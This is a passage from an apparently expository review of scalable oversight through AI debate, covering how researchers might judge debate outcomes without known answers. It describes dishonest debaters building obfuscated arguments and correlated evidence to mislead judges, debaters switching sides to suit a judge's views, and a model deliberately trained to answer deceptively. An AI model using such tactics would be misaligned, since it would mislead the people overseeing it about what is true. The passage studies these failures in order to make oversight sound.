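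Using stronger debaters doesn't reveal f either. If self-play verdicts become more one-sided as debaters improve, the stronger debaters might be better at bringing out the truth or at exploiting a bias in the judge. Both explanations fit the same verdicts, because swapping which answers are labelled correct turns one explanation into the other. Without labels, nobody can check the judge's confidence, so verdicts given with 90% confidence might be right 90% of the time or 10%.

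Adding judges helps only if the researcher makes further assumptions. Statisticians can estimate each judge's accuracy from how often the judges agree, but the classical methods assume that judges err independently. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) points out that AI judges share training data and model families, so their errors may not be independent. Even with independent errors, the researcher would have to assume that most of the judges are right more often than wrong, because the judges would agree just as often if every judge's rates of right and wrong verdicts were swapped.

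### Is lying harder than refuting a lie?

The 2018 claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie is an assumption about f. If it holds for every question in a set, then f is 1, because the true answer is always easier to defend when the debaters are capable and well matched. The judge's usual verdict in self-play could then serve as the label.

The claim requires a judge who follows a refutation and changes their mind. Irving and colleagues worried about a debater who opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes. The opponent's reply may rest on premises that both debaters accept but the judge doesn't. They argued that above some level of judging ability, only the debaters' abilities limit what debate can achieve, but they didn't know whether people are above that level. Skilled debaters would probably learn to influence the judge's prejudices, which would help if prejudices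 are easier to reduce than to inflame, and do harm otherwise.

Later experiments give some reason to doubt that verdicts alone can separate persuasiveness from truthfulness. In the logic debates that Kenton and colleagues reviewed in 2024, the losing debater had often found the flaw. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), human judges seemed to do better when they relied on concrete physical evidence, although the sample was small. No type of reasoning protected them from the biases under study.

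When labels are available, the truth advantage tests the claim directly, and it was positive in the story experiments. This test can't be run without labels, and applying the story result to unsolved questions assumes that the judge is as good at judging them as it was at judging the stories. Even a labelled test can't rule out that a more skilful liar could persuade the judge of a false answer.

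Irving and colleagues recognised a similar problem in debates about questions that are too hard to answer. They wanted debaters to be able to win by admitting ignorance and justifying it. If debaters did this constantly, researchers would notice that debate had become useless. But if a debater answered confidently when it should have admitted ignorance, and its opponent couldn't win by pointing this out, researchers might not notice.

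### Flaws that neither debater can find

A more serious objection applies even if the judge makes no mistakes. Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano described it in 2020, after running debates between people on physics questions, and called it the problem of obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater builds a long argument for a false answer, designed so that both sides know it contains an error but neither knows where.

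Suppose the question is whether some enormous number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. The honest debater can prove that it isn't prime with a quick test that doesn't find its factors. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that there is no factor below X and none between X and the square root of the number. One of these two claims must be false, but the honest debater can't say which without knowing roughly where the smaller factor is, and nobody knows how to work that out for a large enough number. If the dishonest debater keeps dividing the ranges, after ten rounds there are 1,024 claims and only one is false, so a claim picked at random will be true 99.9% of the time.

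If the judge rejected every argument whose opponent insisted that it had an error somewhere, a dishonest debater could defeat a long, correct argument by saying the same about it. Barnes and Christiano didn't think the prime-number example would defeat debate in practice, because the honest debater could explain why finding factors is so much harder than testing for them. The physics questions worried them more. As far as they could tell, it was possible to build an obfuscated argument for every question they had studied, and they found no reliable way to distinguish these from honest arguments of similar length.

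A debater that learned to obfuscate would gain rating points, and without labels this would look like any other improvement. With labels, experimenters would see the truth advantage shrink as debaters got better at obfuscating. But the story experiments were unlikely to reveal this, because a debater who has read the story can usually find the passage that exposes a false answer. A proper test would need questions whose answers the experimenters know, but on which a capable debater can't find the flaw in a false argument.

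The same project found another way that win rates can reward the less truthful side, even when the judge knows exactly what happened. Suppose an event has a 98% chance of happening, and an honest debater says 98% while an overconfident one says 99.99%. If the win goes to whoever put more probability on what happened, the overconfident debater wins 98% of the time, which is a rating lead of 676 points. The researchers' solution was to score the probabilities instead of counting wins. Under a logarithmic score, the honest debater averages −0.098 and the overconfident one −0.184, because the overconfident debater gets a much larger penalty when the event doesn't happen.

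### Shifting the burden of proof

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) responds to obfuscated arguments by changing which side has to find the flaw. One debater, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, only gives a probability that each one is true. The prover must then choose a probability and argue that it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that smaller claim. If neither side can find the error, the prover can't reliably show that any of the estimator's probabilities is wrong, and the estimator wins on average. In a code review, for instance, the estimator could give low probabilities to the parts that looked risky without having to find a bug, and the prover would have to answer with tests.

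The researchers prove that an honest prover can always win if it has a "stable" argument, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't overturn the conclusion. They also prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover without using much more computation than the prover, even if the argument is unstable. However, the protocol rejects some correct answers when the only efficient arguments for them are unstable. An early version of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong. Three researchers who later joined as co-authors found and corrected the error.

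Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, illustrate the difference between stable and delicate arguments. Alice says that a modelling assumption is sound because most published papers in the field support it. If she claims that two-thirds of them do when there is no such majority, she must be lying about at least a sixth of all the papers. Her opponent, Bob, will then catch a lie at least a quarter of the time by checking one of her supposedly supportive papers at random. If she claims only 50 papers out of 99, a single bad one would reverse her conclusion, and Bob might have to check all 50. In the paper's new protocol, Bob can win by showing that an argument is this delicate.

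Their protocol repeats this process at each level of the argument. If each claim splits into 99 smaller ones, three steps produce 970,299 claims at the bottom. Bob's chance of reaching a false one is at least one in 64 per attempt, so 300 attempts would catch a lying Alice about 99% of the time. Honesty is the best strategy for both sides on every individual question, whatever the opponent does. By contrast, the 2025 guarantee for the estimator holds on average and depends on fitting the estimator's strategy to a particular prover.

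Both protocols treat the human judge as an oracle, a black box that answers each simple question. They define the correct answer to the big question as whatever a full check using that oracle would produce, so if people consistently misjudge some kind of simple claim, their mistake becomes part of the "correct" answer. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that treats the judge as a black box can do substantially better than theirs on such problems. Further progress would require assumptions about how human answers relate to one another.

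Ratings are a poor way to test these guarantees. The 2025 result concerns an estimator built to beat one particular prover, which is closer to exploitability than to an average result against a pool of opponents. The estimator can also win when the prover's answer is true but its argument is delicate. And a researcher would still need labels to check whether the judge answered the simple questions correctly.

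Checking the arguments themselves could help more. Bob can work out how fragile Alice's argument is from its structure and the truth values she claims. Other conditions are harder to check. The 2025 version of prover-estimator debate obtained stability by taking a majority vote over independent pieces of evidence, but acknowledged that the judge could not verify their independence. The forum post *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction* argues that a dishonest prover could supply evidence that passes every check the judge can run but is correlated enough to make the vote unreliable. A simple example is ten papers that all used the same faulty dataset. The post's author doesn't work on debate protocols and says that nobody who does has checked the argument.

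### When the judge is sometimes wrong

Some theorists have tried to allow for judges who make mistakes. *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK AI Security Institute, treats the judge as an oracle that may be systematically wrong and looks for changes to the debate protocol that would limit the effect of those errors. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) proposes methods for computations whose result stays the same when a small fraction of the human answers are wrong. Assuming that few answers are wrong is weaker than assuming a perfect judge, but someone still has to know that it is true. A rating can't show what fraction of verdicts are wrong, because it counts wrong and right verdicts the same way.

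Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, study how a few wrong verdicts affect debaters that are still learning. In each round, one debater proposes an answer, both debaters argue, and the judge gives a verdict. The debaters never see the true answer. Lechner and colleagues count verdicts against the proposed answer separately from proposed answers that are false. Both counts are zero if both debaters play perfectly and know exactly how an accurate judge decides. Debaters that are still learning about the judge can propose a true answer and defend it badly, or propose a false one that their opponent fails to refute. The win rate reflects only the verdicts, so it doesn't measure truthfulness even when the judge is faultless.

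Wrong verdicts can make the problem much worse. For any fixed number d above 1, Lechner and colleagues show that there are problems on which the best deterministic learner makes d mistakes when every verdict is right, but every learner makes a number of mistakes at least proportional to d × k when k verdicts are wrong. Ignoring the constant of proportionality, if d is 10 and the judge gets 20 verdicts out of 1,000 wrong, the learner could make about 200 mistakes. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees a label after each round, some methods have an error rate that eventually approaches the share of wrong labels. Learning from debate may never get that close. These are worst cases, and Lechner and colleagues don't claim that debates about stories or mathematics behave this way. But they show that a judge with a low error rate isn't necessarily good enough for training.

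Researchers can at least put a lower limit on the judge's error rate without labels. If a judge reads the same debate twice, with the debaters' positions reversed, and picks different answers, one verdict must be wrong (assuming exactly one answer is correct). If this happens in 30 of 100 debates, at least 30 of the 200 verdicts (15%) are wrong. The other 70 debates might all have the right verdict or all have the wrong one, so the judge's accuracy could be anywhere from 15% to 85%.

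## What evidence can replace known correct answers?

Researchers without labels can look for contradictions between verdicts, test whether an argument's style changes who wins, or check some of the debaters' claims. They can also measure a judge on questions with known answers and hope the results carry over to others. Each method replaces the missing labels with an assumption, and some of these assumptions have done badly when researchers tested them.

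### Looking for contradictions

Reading a debate twice with the arguments in a different order is a simple consistency check. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposes a wider range of checks for models whose answers people can't grade. The researcher picks questions whose correct answers must be related in a known way. If a model's answers break that relation, at least one of them is wrong. For example, if a football team has a 50% chance of winning the World Cup, it must have at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage.

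They tested this on Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays far better than any person. Rotating or mirroring a board with no pawns and no castling doesn't change who should win. Leela rates positions from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. In 0.6% of 200,000 such positions, its ratings differed by more than 0.25 between orientations. A beginner could therefore show that Leela had misjudged a position without knowing which rating was wrong.

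Fluri and colleagues tested whether GPT-4's forecasts contradicted each other. The probability that an event happens and the probability that it doesn't should add up to 100%, but GPT-4's missed that total by more than 20 percentage points on 10.9% of the questions. Telling it to consider both versions of a question before answering cut this to 2.9%. However, rewording a question then changed its forecast by more than 20 points in 17.3% of cases, up from 12.5%. They treat this as slight evidence that a model can improve on one check without becoming more consistent in general.

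The same approach would work for debates. A researcher could hold one debate on a claim and another on its negation. If the judge accepts both, one verdict must be wrong. But a judge who firmly believes something false will pass every such check, because their verdicts will be consistent.

Models often repeat the same wrong answer when a question is asked again. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) gave GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 finance questions with known answers, then repeated each question with changes such as rewording or reordered options. Discarding the answers that varied most reduced the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%, but 60% of the wrong answers remained. In 78% of these remaining errors, the model had given the same wrong answer every time.

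Comparing the two models didn't solve the problem, because they shared these consistent errors 3.5 times as often as they would have if their mistakes were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models both get a question wrong, they usually give the same wrong answer more often than they would by chance, and that more accurate models agree more. Agreement between judges could therefore become less informative as the judges improve.

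### Rewarding answers that help predict other answers

Peer prediction is a more elaborate way to use agreement. Economists developed it to get honest answers from people when nobody can check them, and Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied it to language models. Several models, the participants, answer the same question. Another model, called the expert, estimates how likely one participant is to have given its answer, first without any help and then after reading another participant's answer. The participant whose answer the expert read receives the score

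log P(other answer | this answer) − log P(other answer).

If reading the answer raises the expert's estimate from 20% to 40%, the score is log 2, or about 0.69. If the estimate drops from 20% to 10%, the score is about −0.69. The idea is that someone who understands a tricky problem can often predict where others will go wrong, but someone who doesn't can't predict what a better-informed person will say, so honest and informative answers should earn the highest scores.

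Qiu and colleagues prove that if all the models start with the same expectations about one another's answers, no participant can gain by being the only one to lie. The result also holds approximately when expectations differ, as long as there are enough participants and experts. It doesn't cover participants that coordinate their lies.

In one experiment, the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to give deceptive answers, then used peer-prediction scores to train it back towards honesty. It regained most of the accuracy it had lost, even though the expert model had only 135 million parameters, about a sixtieth as many as Llama. Training with rewards from a conventional AI judge worked less well, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

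Peer prediction also got better at telling honest models from deceptive ones as the expert became weaker relative to the participants. Qiu and colleagues explain this by comparing the expert to a juror. A lying witness does little damage when the juror can work out the truth alone, but a juror who understands nothing relies on the witnesses completely, so a lie makes the juror's prediction much worse.

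The scores track accuracy much better in some subjects than in others. The correlation between a model's average score and its accuracy was 0.82 in biology and 0.80 in mathematics, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. The researchers suspect that models' expectations differ more outside the sciences. Shared mistakes would also make the scores less reliable, since two models that make the same mistake predict each other's answers very well.

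In a test with four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones once at least half the participants were deceptive. The method worked better with a much smaller expert. Qiu and colleagues recommend choosing the expert by trying several on a small set of questions with known answers, so in practice the method still needs some of them.

Peer prediction also scores a model's own answers, whereas most debate experiments assign debaters the answers they defend. To use it, a researcher would have to collect each debater's own answer before the debate. The scores might indicate which debater is better informed or more honest, but not whether its arguments would lead a judge to the correct answer.

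### Changing the style of one side

Without labels, a researcher can measure how much a feature of an argument affects the verdict. They add the feature to one side's arguments in some debates and to the other side's in the rest, then count how often the altered side wins.

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* reports an experiment of this kind with 369 people. Language models debated four detective stories, with one side accusing the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. The researchers altered one side's arguments using one of four styles, which they call anchoring, fallacy oversight, pro-jargon and verbosity, and left the other side's unchanged. Each person read one debate and chose a side.

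The researchers then fitted the model

log-odds that the person picks side A = α + βX,

where X is 1 if side A had the altered style, −1 if side B had it, and 0 if neither did.

| Side with the altered style | People | Picked side A | Fitted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 148 | 66.9% | 69.3% |
| Neither | 72 | 70.8% | 61.0% |
| B | 149 | 49.7% | 52.0% |

The estimated effect of style is half the difference between the fitted values in the top and bottom rows, or 8.6 percentage points (95% interval from 2.9 to 14.2). The calculation uses only which side had the style and which side the person picked. If we swapped the culprit and the innocent suspect in every story, the judges' accuracy would change but the estimated effect would not. A researcher could therefore make the same measurement on unsolved questions.

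Each side had the altered style about equally often, so the altered side would have won about half the time if style made no difference. It won 58.6% of the 297 altered debates, which means about one in seven of its wins came from style. On the rating scale, β equals about 64 points, roughly the gap between the two highest-rated debaters that people judged in Khan and colleagues' experiment.

The experiment probably overstates the effect of a typical change of style, because the researchers tried each altered debate on six AI models and kept it only if at least one moved towards the altered side and none moved away. The verbose arguments also contained an extra supporting reason, so their effect may not come from style alone. Estimates for the four styles ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant on its own.

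The middle row of the table is also puzzling. Side A won slightly more often with no alterations than with the style in its favour, while giving the style to side B lowered side A's win rate by 21 points. With only 72 people in the unaltered debates, this could be chance, but the styles may also have helped one side more than the other.

The researchers report that speaking order also had a large effect. People were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But the culprit's accuser always spoke first in two of the stories and always second in the other two, so the first two may have been easier to solve. The estimate for style doesn't have this weakness, because the researchers gave the style to each side in every story.

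Even a perfect measurement of style would leave the judge's accuracy unknown. In the unaltered debates, people picked the culprit only 51% of the time, so removing the four styles would not have made them good judges of these stories. About 30% of the people who read altered debates correctly identified which side had the style. They chose that side less often than the other readers did (48% versus 63%), but they were no better at finding the culprit. Researchers can also test only the styles they think of, and a debater trained to win might discover others.

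### Does a debater win by arguing what it believes?

Researchers can also ask what the debater believes, and compare its ratings when it argues for and against that belief. The calculation works like the truth advantage, with the debater's belief in place of the label. Higher ratings when debaters argue for what they believe would be some evidence that the debate rewards honesty.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, tried this on moral dilemmas and contentious questions of opinion. They asked four models each question five times and took the most common answer as the model's belief. They then reworded the questions and dropped any where a model changed its answer, leaving 145 of 300. The models debated one another, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge.

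All four models had higher ratings when they argued for what they believed. Carro and colleagues see this as support for the claim that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. But when GPT-5 compared arguments by the same model without being told which side the model believed, it rated the arguments against the model's beliefs as clearer and more relevant. Those arguments also tended to include more evidence. The researchers suggest that arguing against one's beliefs may take more elaborate reasoning, which could look like higher quality, but they are unsure whether this explanation, which comes from human psychology, applies to AI models.

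Another possible explanation is that the judge shared the debaters' beliefs. In debates where both sides wrote at the same time, the judge picked the same answer to a question 84.5% of the time on average, regardless of which models debated or which side each took. Carro and colleagues conclude that the judge's prior beliefs substantially influenced its decisions. If models trained on similar data share most of their moral views, a debater arguing for its own belief is usually also arguing for the judge's, and could win more often even with weaker arguments. Questions on which the two debaters disagree would make a better test, especially if the judge has no opinion.

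Letting debaters choose their own side wouldn't reliably reveal their beliefs either. Before some debates, the researchers described a judge with views opposed to the debater's and asked the debater which side it wanted to defend. Debaters often switched to the side this judge would prefer, but they rarely switched when they had no description of the judge.

Carro and colleagues call the measure of belief relatively weak. It depends on a model giving the same answer repeatedly, and the finance models also repeated many wrong answers. Even a perfect measure would show only whether a debater was sincere, and a debater can sincerely believe something false. Nobody could calculate judge accuracy on these questions to check whether sincerity had led to better verdicts.

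### Checking parts of the argument

A judge who can't check the answer may be able to check some of the claims behind it. The quotation software in the story debates does this, but it can't stop a debater from misrepresenting a genuine quotation, as happened in the Tangier debate.

A small experiment in 2026 gave the judge a more flexible check. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B debated each of 106 questions three times. The questions were about three fictional worlds, each described in about a page of text that the debaters could read but the judge could not. Each question had a correct answer and a plausible wrong one. Before giving a verdict, the judge could ask a third copy of the model, which had the text, whether a particular claim was true. That copy could reply "yes", "no" or "not addressed".

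The table shows how often the debater with the wrong answer won. The larger judge was another copy of Llama 3.3 70B, and the smaller was Llama 3 8B.

| Claims the judge could check | Larger judge | Smaller judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | Not tested |

A few checks made both judges worse. With two checks, the larger judge's wrong verdicts rose from about 6 in 318 debates to about 30, too large an increase to be chance. The smaller judge's results are less certain. The perfect score with 20 checks comes from only 39 debates, so the true rate of wrong verdicts could be as high as about 7%.

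The transcripts suggest two reasons for the extra mistakes. The first is that the checker was sometimes wrong. In one case, the judge asked whether the text said that a government had paid a fine "without dispute". The text said that it had paid and didn't mention a dispute, but the checker replied "no" instead of "not addressed", which counted against the honest debater. Such errors were more common with the larger judge. The second is that the judge sometimes asked the checker about a true but irrelevant claim by the dishonest debater, got a "yes", and took this as support for the whole argument. The smaller judge did this more often.

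The larger judge had little room to improve in this experiment because it was right 98% of the time without any checks. The correct answers may have sounded more plausible. But both mistakes could easily occur elsewhere. A check can show whether a claim is true, but the judge still has to decide which claims matter and what follows from them. Without labels, the researcher wouldn't know that the checks had made the verdicts worse, and might trust the verdicts more because the judge had confirmed some of the facts.

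Checking also requires a reliable source of answers to the smaller questions. For a fictional world, that source is a page of text, but for a long proof or a claim about a new drug, a single step might be almost as hard to check as the conclusion.

### Calibrating on questions with known answers

A more direct approach is to measure the truth advantage on questions with labels and assume that it is the same on questions without them. Suppose a judge picks the correct answer in 80 out of 100 debates between copies of the same debater, which is a truth advantage of 241 points. With only 100 questions, the error range is about 72% to 88% accuracy, or 164 to 346 points. More labelled questions would narrow this range, but they wouldn't show whether the advantage is the same on unlabelled questions.

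The detective stories show how badly this assumption can fail. All four used the same debate format, instructions and pool of judges. Among the 242 people whose written explanations the researchers analysed, accuracy on the four stories was 72%, 66%, 51% and 29%. If the debaters were equally skilled, the truth advantage was +164 points on the easiest story and −156 on the hardest. A researcher with labels for only the easiest story would have trusted the verdicts on the hardest, which were usually wrong.

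Averaging over many stories would give a better estimate for similar stories. But labelled questions differ systematically from unlabelled ones, because somebody has been able to answer them. They are likely to be easier and to have answers that fit what people already believe, and debaters may find the flaws in their false answers more easily. These differences would make the truth advantage larger on the labelled questions, so calibration would tend to make debate look more reliable than it is.

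Zhang and colleagues found that even within finance, 48% of a model's wrong answers were highly consistent on an introductory exam for financial analysts, compared with 83% on questions that required calculations from company accounts. They recommend checking a small labelled sample in each new field before trusting consistency there. This advice makes sense for debate too, though it can't help in a field with no labelled questions.

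A judge's confidence doesn't reliably indicate accuracy across different settings either. More confident human judges were right more often in the 2026 experiment on scientific and technical topics, but in the detective debates, those who gave one of the top two confidence ratings were right less than half the time.

Researchers can at least test the assumption on labelled questions. They could calibrate on one subject and predict judge accuracy in another, or calibrate on easy questions and predict accuracy on harder ones. If those predictions fail, researchers have little reason to expect better ones for questions that nobody can answer. Even if they succeed, researchers still have to assume that the pattern holds for questions harder than any with a label. Kenton and colleagues found weaker results on questions without a hidden text, so patterns don't always carry over from one kind of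 question to another.

The debaters also have to behave the same way on labelled and unlabelled questions. A debater that recognises a well-known solved problem might argue honestly on it and differently on other questions. Mixing the labelled questions in with the others would make this harder, but only if the debater can't tell which ones are labelled.

### Waiting for the answer

Debaters could argue about questions whose answers will only be known later, such as whether a regulator will approve a certain drug by next June. The researcher would record the verdict now and score it in June. This avoids one of the problems with calibration, because nobody could have known the answers at the time of the debate.

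Events also involve luck, so the outcome is a noisy label. If the more likely outcome of each question has a 70% chance of happening, a judge who always picks it will be right only 70% of the time in the long run, however good the debaters are, and the measured truth advantage can't exceed 147 points. Measuring accuracy to within 5 percentage points would take about 320 questions, and more if one event, such as an election, settles several of them. Asking judges for probabilities would use the results more efficiently than counting right and wrong verdicts.

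Researchers can avoid waiting for outcomes by using events that have already happened, but then the models may know the outcomes from their training data. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, of which only 414 had no suspected leaks.

Across all 568 questions, the errors of any two models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for typical human forecasters. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, since a surprising result increases everyone's error. But it limits how much a panel of AI judges could add before the outcomes are known. If three models' errors are equally large and have a correlation of 0.77, averaging their forecasts reduces the variance of the error by only about 15%. With a correlation of 0.2, the reduction would be 53%.

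The delay is also a problem when models change quickly. By the time a one-year forecast resolves, the laboratory may have replaced both the debaters and the judge, so the result would describe a combination no longer in use. Questions that resolve within a few weeks would shorten the delay, but they may not resemble the long-term questions for which researchers most need a reliable judge. Many important questions, such as whether a safety argument contains a hidden flaw, have no resolution date at all.
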